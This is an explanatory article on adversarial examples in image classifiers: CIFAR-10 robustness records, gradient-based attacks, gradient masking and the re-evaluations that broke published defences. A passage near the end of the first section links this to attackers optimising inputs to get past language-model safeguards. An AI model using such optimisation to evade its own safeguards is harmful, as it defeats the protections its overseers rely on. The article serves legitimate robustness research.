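# The slow progress of adversarial robustness in image classifiers and what it predicts for language-model safeguards

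## Adversarial examples and the CIFAR-10 benchmark

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic, using numbers (the weights) set by training on many labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered on purpose to make the model get it wrong. The change is usually hard for a person to see, yet it can switch the model's answer from a confident correct label to an equally confident wrong one.

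Researchers have known about adversarial examples since 2013 and have been trying to build classifiers that resist them ever since. Much of that work uses CIFAR-10, a small collection of pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right. In mid-2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) set a record with a model trained specifically to resist attack, which got 73.71% of the pictures right after an attacker had altered them. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) raised the record to 75.28% the same year, and Bunzel found that figure still at the top of the public leaderboard two years later.

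### The pictures and the permitted change

The CIFAR-10 images come from a much larger collection of tiny colour images that groups at MIT and New York University had gathered from the web (Krizhevsky, 2009, *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*). Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton sorted 60,000 of them into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickups (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

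Each CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, about the size of a desktop icon. Each pixel consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so the classifier receives a picture as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

An attacker may change those numbers only within a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). The standard CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, so each number may move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of its range. A red value of 120, for example, may become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 numbers at once, each in its own direction. Even counting only whole steps, each number has 17 possible values, so a single picture has 17^3,072 permitted variants. That figure has close to 3,800 digits, far too many variants to check one by one.

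The budget is one half of the threat model, the rules on what an attacker may do and know. The other half, what the attacker may know, is very generous to the attacker in the standard test. The test is white-box, meaning the attacker can read every weight in the model and compute its gradients. The gradients show how strongly, and in which direction, a tiny change to each of the image's 3,072 numbers would affect the model's output.

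The rule "at most 8 steps for any number" limits the L-infinity norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single number, ignoring signs. The main alternative is the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms allow different attacks. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, moving all 3,072 numbers by the full 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that the usual CIFAR-10 test in L2 allows. But an attacker limited to 0.5 in L2 could move a single number by half its range, which the L-infinity rule forbids. Bunzel describes the L2 test at 0.5 as the weaker threat, and models score higher on it. The headline figures above use L-infinity at 8/255.

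Neither norm measures what a person would notice. Shifting a photograph of a ship one pixel to the left changes the pixel values along every sharp edge by far more than 8 steps, yet the picture looks the same to anyone. The budget is a convenient stand-in for "too small to matter" that a computer can enforce exactly.

### What the accuracy figures count

A test picture of a horse counts towards clean accuracy if the model labels the unaltered picture "horse". Attack programs then search the permitted variants of the picture for one that the model labels as something else. The picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the strongest known attacks all fail. A picture that the model mislabels before any attack can't count towards robust accuracy, because the permitted variants include the unaltered picture.

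The attack program searches for a variant of the image that the classifier mislabels, and it can miss one that exists. A horse image that survives every known attack might still be misclassified under a better one. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by including the image only if the classifier labels it correctly and somebody has proved that no variant within the budget changes that label, or has shown this by a statistical method with a stated level of confidence.

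For a given model and perturbation budget, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation lies between its certified accuracy and its measured robust accuracy. Better attacks can only lower the robust accuracy, and better proofs can only raise the certified accuracy. RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under standard attacks. Its maintainers write that they mostly focus on "empirical robustness", although they also accept models that come with proofs.

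The model that set the 2024 record, by Bartoldson and colleagues, correctly labelled 9,368 of 10,000 unaltered images and 7,371 after the attack. Of the 2,629 images it mislabelled after the attack, it had mislabelled 632 before the attack and had labelled the other 1,997 correctly.

The same team then examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that the model got wrong. Three team members labelled them, as did GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, which can also read images. The team classed a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one of the humans did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures no longer fitted their labels, because the attack had either made them unreadable or made them look like a different animal. If humans would have had no trouble with the 7,371 pictures that the model got right, their average score on the whole attacked set would be about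 90%. That figure is rough, because the study was small and the researchers were their own subjects. The study does show that an attack within the 8/255 budget can change what people see in a picture this small. People could by and large still recognise the remaining 1,902 pictures, which the best model of the day could not.

### How the effect came to light

Before 2013 most people who built these networks assumed that a tiny change to a picture would not change its label, since a tiny change does not turn one object into another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this assumption was false. They took a correctly labelled picture, picked a wrong label, and used a standard optimisation routine to search for the smallest change (in L2) that would make the network output that wrong label. Finding the exact minimum is too hard for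 a neural network, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that small changes to an input caused misclassification for every network and every sample tested. The changes made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classify a random selection of photographs as "ostrich". Pixel values changed by an average of 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, or less than 2 on a 0-to-255 scale. The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs, and it is still used.

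"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero. Adversarial inputs lie in small pockets that random sampling almost never hits but a directed search finds easily, so a model can score very well on a normal test set and still have many of these pockets.

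Adversarial changes could also cause errors in networks they weren't built against. Changes built against one small digit-recognition network made a second, smaller one misclassify 20.3% of the digits, while larger random noise caused the second network no errors. Changes built against the second network made the first misclassify only 6.6%. Although the transfer was partial, an attacker who cannot read a model's weights may make some progress by attacking a substitute.

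### Many small pushes in the same direction

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, which are easy to fool when they have enough inputs. The first guess had been that the networks are highly nonlinear, so their outputs change erratically between training examples.

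The argument needs only multiplication and addition. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". An attacker who wants "cat" raises every number that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every number that has a negative weight by ε. Each of these moves pushes the total up by ε times the size of that weight. Nothing cancels, so the total rises by

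ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|).

If every weight has size 0.01, the sum in brackets is 30.72, and with ε = 8/255 the score rises by about 0.96, although no number in the picture changes by more than about 3% of its range. A picture that scored −0.5, which is a 62% probability of dog under the usual conversion, now scores +0.46, which is a 61% probability of cat.

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing here. If a coin flip decides whether each number goes up or down by 8/255, the pushes mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by something like 0.017. The attacker's version is about 55 times stronger, and the entire difference lies in the choice of signs. Goodfellow and colleagues put the general rule as ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. The budget per input stays fixed while the damage grows with n. A colour picture of 224 by 224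 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and with weights of the same size the same 3% would move the total by 47. (Nothing guarantees that the weights do stay the same size as the pictures grow, so the rule describes a tendency rather than a law.)

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the picture, then moves each pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This takes one backward pass, where the 2013 method needed a long search. The method is exact for a linear model but approximate for a deep network. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though with a large ε of a quarter of the full pixel range. On CIFAR-10 pictures, rescaled and with ε = 0.1 on that scale, a more complex network mislabelled 87.15% and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong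 labels.

The sign method's success with so little computation was the main evidence for the linear account, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Many networks consist of numerous linear pieces, and the account assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on roughly the same piece. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this. The path between the two images crosses many pieces, and the sign method's directions cross noticeably more of them than random directions do. The small changes could still add up if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes, which a count of pieces does not measure. The arithmetic is therefore certain for linear models and instructive for deep ones, but researchers have not settled on one full explanation. Theoretical work continues with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*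 (2026), whose title states its claim about the type of network that long dominated image recognition.

### Why such a small problem became the test

An image classifier that mistakes a frog for a truck does little harm. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, made the same point in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* with a photograph of a tabby cat that, after a small change, is classified as "guacamole" with 99% confidence. He and others studied such mistakes because they are about the cleanest example of a general problem, the gap between how a model behaves on ordinary inputs and on the worst input somebody can find.

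The goal is exact. The label should stay correct for every change to the picture within the budget, and a program can check both the label and the budget without human judgement. Testing a defence is also easy, because an attack uses the same procedure as training. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce its error, while an attack adjusts the picture to increase it. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," as Carlini put it. He contrasted this with ordinary software, where people have to hunt for bugs one at a time, and said he could tell within two days whether a new defence against adversarial examples works. The task is also easy for people. A five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole, so the difficulty of the pictures doesn't explain a model's failure, except on the several hundred that an attack really does spoil.

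The benchmark's clean definition makes it less realistic. A real attacker would seldom have the model's full weights, and would have no reason to limit the change in each pixel value to 8 steps out of 255. Carlini conceded that giving attackers total access to the model and free choice over every pixel may have made the problem too hard. Still, researchers chose this problem themselves and, by his count, wrote over 9,000 papers on it in about ten years. In his judgement, they made very limited progress.

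Carlini was speaking to people who work on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers add safeguards to stop these models from giving prohibited help, for example by training them to refuse or by filtering their inputs and outputs. Attackers look for inputs that get past the safeguards, sometimes by automated search, much as Szegedy and colleagues searched for altered images that a classifier would label as ostriches. Bartoldson and colleagues inferred from the image work that if nobody can secure a classifier on a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10, securing far larger models may be impractical or even impossible. Carlini thought text might be the easier problem because it gives an attacker far fewer dimensions to work with, but he also thought nobody would be able to tell whether a given defence had solved it. Neither inference follows automatically from CIFAR-10 scores. How well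 the image record predicts the performance of language-model safeguards against attackers who optimise their inputs depends on how reliable the scores are, where the gains came from, and how much the two problems have in common.

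## How robustness is measured and why most claimed defences failed

A classifier's measured robust accuracy depends on how well evaluators search for altered images it misclassifies. Three studies between 2017 and 2020 re-tested 32 published defences and detectors with better searches. Thirty gave less protection than their papers had claimed, and many gave none.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It splits the fast gradient sign method into many small steps and adds a correction after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a single step as

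x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)) )

Here x_t is the picture after t steps and y is its correct label. L is the loss, which the attacker tries to increase. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. The gradient ∇ₓL contains 3,072 slopes, one for each number in the picture, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. α is the step size. Π is the projection, which moves any number outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value.

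Take a red value of 120 with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The attack begins at a random point inside the budget, say 117. If the slope is positive at every step, the value moves to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. A sixth step would take it to 129, but the permitted range ends at 128, so the projection sets it to 128. The program computes a fresh gradient for the altered picture before each step because the other 3,071 numbers move at the same time, which can change the best direction for this value.

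Random starts give the attacker several tries, since a search that follows the gradient can stop at a local maximum of the loss when a higher one is nearby. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they granted that a few isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Their evidence came from networks whose gradients were useful for finding attacks, and many defences later turned out to lack such gradients.

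### A failed attack gives only an upper bound

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack. They built it by adversarial training, the approach that has held up best since, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 86.0% on images made by attacking an ordinarily trained copy of the network. Attacking the model directly reduced accuracy to 56.1% with a single gradient step, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% with twenty. Testing with only the single step would have given a figure ten points higher than the twenty-step attack did.

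Robust accuracy measured by attack is always an upper bound on the true figure, because an attack can miss misclassified variants of an image, but any it finds are real errors.

A tester should therefore also pool attacks picture by picture. Suppose two attacks each break 40 of 100 pictures, and 15 of those pictures are broken by both. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they break 65 pictures, so the tester should report 35%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommended this way of counting.

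An attack can also fall short because it was not run for long enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested a defence that trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels. The paper proposing the defence reported 48.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the standard budget), after an attack of ten steps, each a tenth of the budget long. Ten such steps add up to exactly one budget, so a search that began at a random point near one edge of the allowed range could not reach the other. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% after three repeats from new starting points. They then added a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted, misclassified picture and works back towards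 the original, and accuracy fell to 5%. Repeating that attack a few times reduced it to 0%.

### Gradient masking

Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds adversarial examples by following the model's gradients. A defence can make those gradients useless without correcting any of the model's errors. PGD then finds few adversarial examples, and the model appears more robust than it is. This is called gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues identified three forms of it.

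One form makes the gradient useless at a particular step of the computation. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A value of 0.69 produces the same row. Small changes therefore have no effect until the value crosses 0.7, where the row changes abruptly, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The defence's designers knew that ordinary PGD could not work on such codes, so they built a substitute attack, which left the model with 50% accuracy at the standard budget. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's answer but a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong, but over many steps it was accurate enough for the attack to reduce accuracy to 0%.

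Randomness can also mask gradients. One defence for large photographs resized each picture to a random size and padded it randomly with zeros before classifying it, so the gradient for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Its designers tried an attack over a small fixed set of resizings, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation, and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

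The remaining form comes from very long computations. PixelDefend used a generative model (a network that has learned what ordinary pictures look like) to clean the picture over many passes before classification. Differentiating through those passes produces gradients that shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and argued that the difficulty of differentiating ruled out an attack on the whole system. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the cleaning step left the picture unchanged, which is roughly true, and accuracy fell to 9%.

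Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of gradient masking. A single-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step one. An attacker who cannot see the weights does better than one who can. Random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD missed. Allowing larger changes to the image doesn't raise the attack's success rate. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.

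The last of these is the easiest to check by hand. If each pixel value may move by half its range, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey square. The classifier must give that square a single label, so it can be right at most 10% of the time on a test set with ten equal classes. One defence in Tramèr and colleagues' study, which combined many small networks through error-correcting codes, reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget. Its paper presented the curve of accuracy against budget as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew. The code had a numerical fault, because it took logarithms and exponentials in a sequence that destroyed the gradient. Once Tramèr and colleagues removed those operations and strengthened the attack, accuracy at the standard budget dropped from the reported 57% to under 5%.

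### The re-evaluations of 2017, 2018 and 2020

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined detectors, which try to spot attacked pictures and reject them instead of labelling them correctly. They covered the first seven papers on the subject, which proposed ten methods in total. Three methods trained a second neural network to recognise attacked pictures. Three used principal component analysis, which re-describes a picture by its main directions of variation. Two used other statistical tests, and two blurred the picture or added randomness to the network.

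"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" tested ten detection methods against an attacker who did not know the detector was there, one who knew everything about it, and, where it made sense, one who knew the design but not the trained weights. Six of the ten did much worse than their papers had suggested even against the attacker who did not know about the detector, because the attack was stronger than the ones those papers had used. One detector, which used a second network, had caught 99% of weak attacks but caught only 81% of the stronger ones, and to do that it wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

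Against the fully informed attacker, five of the methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Carlini and Wagner measured how much larger, in the L2 norm, the change had to be for the attack to succeed, rather than using a fixed budget. The best method detected attacks by the randomness of the network's answers. Their first attack on it failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the pictures. A second attack, which averaged over many random versions of the network, fooled it 98% of the time. The change to a CIFAR-10 picture had to be about five times larger, but it was still invisible to a person. Carlini and Wagner called this the only method they had not completely broken.

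One of their findings explains why so many detectors had looked good. Principal component analysis separated attacked from ordinary pictures on MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, because the border pixels of an MNIST digit are almost always exactly zero and attacks had made them slightly positive. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, where pictures have no blank border.

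The 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues has the cleanest design of the three because its count does not depend on which targets the attackers chose. It covered all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine-learning conferences, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. The new attacks broke six of those completely and partly broke the seventh, an MNIST defence that still had 55% accuracy afterwards. (Summaries tend to overstate this. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that all seven were broken.) The other two defences were adversarial training, which had 47% accuracy under attack, and a variant of it.

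By 2020 researchers had accepted the criticism. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no defence paper tested its defence against an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then picked thirteen defences from the leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and got past all of them. Twelve were for images and one was for speech recognition. The attacker needed a median change of 46 steps on a 65,536-step scale to get past the speech defence, compared with 41 for an undefended system.

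The count of thirteen out of thirteen is less informative than seven out of nine. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and, when several would fail for the same reason, kept only one. The thirteen are therefore not a random sample, although the team reported every defence they initially selected. "Got past" also covers a range of outcomes. They aimed to show that each published robustness figure was too high, and some models kept part of their robustness, as the table shows for defences tested on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255.

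| Defence | Published robust accuracy | After re-evaluation | Re-evaluated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (cleans the picture first) | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training (keeps only the largest signals in each layer) | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
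| Error-correcting codes (combines many small networks) | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference (averages over blends with other pictures) | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net with adversarial training (deletes pixels and reconstructs them) | about 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one detector per class, 5% false alarms) | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

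Mixup inference ended within two percentage points of the 42.5% that its underlying model reached without the defence. Three other defences in the table did worse. Thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net each left an adversarially trained model less robust than adversarial training alone would have. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist the attack that generates its training images. If a defence weakens that attack, the model trains on weak examples, learns little, and remains vulnerable to a better attack.

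The asymmetrical defence is the most instructive of the thirteen because Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. Its designers "seemed to have done everything right". They trained one detector for each of the ten classes, and the classifier predicted the class with the highest detector score. They also wrote an adaptive attack that raised the highest score among the wrong classes. But the attack could do this by raising all ten scores together, which left the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and maximised its lead over the others, and accuracy fell by 18 points.

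### Errors in one direction

In all of these cases the first published figure was too high, as one would expect of an upper bound. Careless mistakes in most other measurements are as likely to lower the result as to raise it, but a bug in the attack, too few steps or a badly chosen loss can only make the model look stronger. The person running the attack is usually the one who designed the defence that these mistakes favour.

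The claims that survived were modest from the start. The variant of adversarial training in the 2018 group had a reported accuracy of 16% at about half the standard budget, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. They noted that the original evaluation had used a strong attack, which is why the claim was so low. The claimed accuracy for adversarial training itself was 46%.

None of this needed new science. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the tools for a proper evaluation already existed and that the trouble was in how people used them. Peer review did not catch it either, since reviewers at the leading conferences had accepted all thirteen papers. In one detector's code, the attack left out the sign function from the PGD formula. When a model is confident, the slopes of the ordinary loss can be 0.00001 or smaller, so without the sign function each step barely changes the picture. That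 attack succeeded 8.5% of the time, while the same code with a different loss succeeded over 32% of the time, a gap that is normally a few points. (The detector's designers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had meant to leave the sign out.)

Carlini gave a starker example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. In a recorded demonstration, he ran the authors' own code for a defence that had appeared that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The model had 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the authors' attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the images he tested. The attack was plainly not working, though the paper had an argument for why accuracy rose. Carlini changed one character so that the program followed the gradient in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. That figure is approximate because he used only part of the test set, but no plausible correction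 would make the defence effective.

His point was that image classifiers should have been the easy case, and researchers still published defences that a sign change could break.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

One remedy was to stop letting researchers choose the attacks used to test their own defences. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

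The first is a version of PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls, so a poorly chosen step size can't weaken it. It tries to increase the ordinary loss. The second uses the same search but targets one wrong label at a time. Its loss is the difference between the scores of the target label and the correct label, divided by the spread among the top scores.

The change of loss matters because a model can disable the ordinary one just by producing extreme scores. One of the thirteen defences gave its favoured label a score near 0 and every other label a score near −200. The model's probability for any other label is then about e^−200, which is too small for a computer's usual number format to hold, so it rounds to zero and so does the slope. Dividing by the spread removes the effect, because multiplying all the scores by a constant changes nothing. (Tramèr and colleagues beat that defence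 with a loss of their own and left it with under 0.5% accuracy.)

AutoAttack's third component, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the model label the picture differently, then checks whether that change is within the budget. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters random square patches of the picture and keeps each alteration that makes the model's answer worse. This helps detect gradient masking, because a model with masked gradients will often resist the other three attacks but fail against this one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) gives the settings as 100 iterations and 5 restarts, far more than the ten steps used to support some of the failed claims.

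Croce and Hein ran the set of four attacks on more than 50 models from papers at leading conferences. All but one scored lower than its paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Because they used the same attacks on every model, the scores could also be compared with one another, unlike the papers' own figures.

A fixed test is weak because a designer can build a defence that happens to defeat those four attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argued the same year that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen of their targets. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, addresses this weakness partly through its entry rules. A model must have gradients with respect to its input that are generally non-zero, give the same answer every time for the same picture, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Each rule excludes a form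 of masking that Athalye and colleagues had described, so AutoAttack is mostly run on models for which it is reliable. When somebody finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the maintainers use the lower figure. The rules also keep randomised defences off the main ranking, even if they really work.

Researchers kept proposing defences of the excluded kinds, including test-time defences. These adjust the image or the network's weights for each image they classify, usually by running a small optimisation. Croce and colleagues re-evaluated a range of them in 2022 and found that none was clearly more robust than the fixed model it was built on. Some were less robust, and all needed more computation.

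"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 paper by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposed a defence that feeds the network several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with some random noise, and combines the answers from many of the network's layers. They reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to the leaderboard's best, without adversarial training. Later that year a group that included Carlini and Tramèr found that the randomness and the way of combining answers had masked the gradients. They got round this with standard techniques, most of them from the 2018 study, and reduced the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 15%.

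## Adversarial training and the rise of robust accuracy

Adversarial training means training a model on images that an attack has just altered to fool that model. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017, and every classifier near the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard still relies on it. Their model scores 44% under AutoAttack, while the best models now score 74% or 75%. Better training methods produced a little under half of that rise, and nearly all of that gain came by 2020. The rest came from more training images, and from larger networks and longer training runs that could make use of them.

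### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on pictures as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each picture:

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{δ∈S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to the picture from the set S that the budget allows. E is the average over the training pictures. The attacker chooses δ to reach the inner maximum, and the trainer chooses θ to reach the outer minimum.

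Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent. In the recipe that Bartoldson and colleagues followed, the program adds a random change to each picture in a batch of one or two thousand, then runs ten attack steps of 2/255 against the current network. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. Because the weights have changed, it discards those pictures and makes new ones after each update.

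Mądry and colleagues justified this alternation with Danskin's theorem. If the attack has found the true maximum of the loss, the ordinary weight gradient at the altered picture is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The trainer can therefore ignore how the attacker would respond to the new weights. Projected gradient descent finds only an approximate maximum, and the theorem assumes smoother functions than most networks compute, so the theorem is a good reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

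Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so by a simple count adversarial training takes eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues count the arithmetic more carefully and get nine times, presumably because an attack step can skip the gradients for the weights.

Researchers have tried to avoid that computation by training against a single large attack step. This can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network abruptly learns to resist the one-step attack and loses nearly all its resistance to longer ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that avoided this failure in about half its runs and worked well in those. With an added guard, all four runs avoided it and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on an 18-layer network. That was less than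 half a percentage point above the earlier fast methods in the comparison, although a fast method from 2020 scores only 43.21% on a similar network. The only better result in the comparison came from a multi-step method that needs several times as much computation.

### The TRADES loss

A network that trains only on attacked pictures gets worse at ordinary ones. In 2019 Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a loss called TRADES, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, that lets the trainer choose how much clean accuracy to give up:

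loss = L(f(x), y) + β × max_{δ∈S} KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The second term penalises the network for changing its predicted probabilities under attack, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

Suppose a network gives a picture of a horse a 90% probability of being a horse and 10% of being a dog, and the attack changes these to 60% and 40%. The first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With β = 5, the total is about 1.24, nearly all of it from the change in the probabilities. If the attack had not changed them, the total would have been 0.105.

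The second term doesn't depend on the correct label, so images without reliable labels can still be used to train the network to keep its predictions stable under attack. This turned out to be very important. The first term is still necessary, because a network that labels every image a frog, attacked or not, minimizes the second term perfectly.

In principle, raising β increases robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues tested this in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using one network and 50 million generated training images. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy reached 71.31% at β = 3 but fell to 70.69% at β = 6, so raising β beyond 3 reduced clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy. Others had found that a β of 5 worked best for a different kind of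 network.

### The record from 2017 to 2026

The scores in the table below come from RobustBench, except those in the last row. Most of the record-holders are WideResNets, a family of image networks named by depth and width. A WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design.

After TRADES, Carmon and colleagues (2019) added unlabelled pictures from outside CIFAR-10 to the training data, using labels predicted by an ordinary classifier. Gowal and colleagues (2020) combined outside pictures with a much larger network. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) improved data augmentation, which means training on cropped or blended variants of each picture. Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced the outside pictures with 50 million from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Peng and colleagues (2023) adjusted the network's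 design, and Bartoldson and colleagues raised the number of generated pictures to 300 million.

| Year | Work | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Network (weights) | Extra pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | WideResNet-34-10 (about 46 million) | none |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | WideResNet-34-10 (about 46 million) | none |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% | WideResNet-28-10 (36 million) | real, unlabelled |
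| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 91.10% | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 (267 million) | real |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 92.23% | 66.56% | WideResNet-70-16 (267 million) | real |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% | WideResNet-70-16 (267 million) | 50 million generated |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% | modified WideResNet-70-16 (267 million) | 50 million generated |
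| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 (about 365 million) | 300 million generated |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | ViT-L/2 (302 million) | 50 million generated |

(The figures of 46 and 365 million are estimates from the sizes of neighbouring WideResNets. The TRADES model trained with a budget of 7.9/255, a hair under the standard one.)

The last row needs caution because Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their own model and reported two figures, 74.97% in their summary and 74.94% in their detailed results. In April 2026 the leaderboard did not include the model, and its top entry was still the 73.71% from 2024.

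The table omits MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, because its record did not hold. Its 75.28%, which Bunzel lists as the best result, is the score under AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse takes a finished adversarially trained model and adds an operation that flattens small variations in the network's internal signals. This also masks the gradients, and when evaluators worked around the masking with the technique that broke thermometer encoding, the score fell to 73.10%. That is below the 73.71% that the underlying model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, scores without the addition. Amini and colleagues also applied MeanSparse to Peng and colleagues' model, and there the score fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, two points below the original model.

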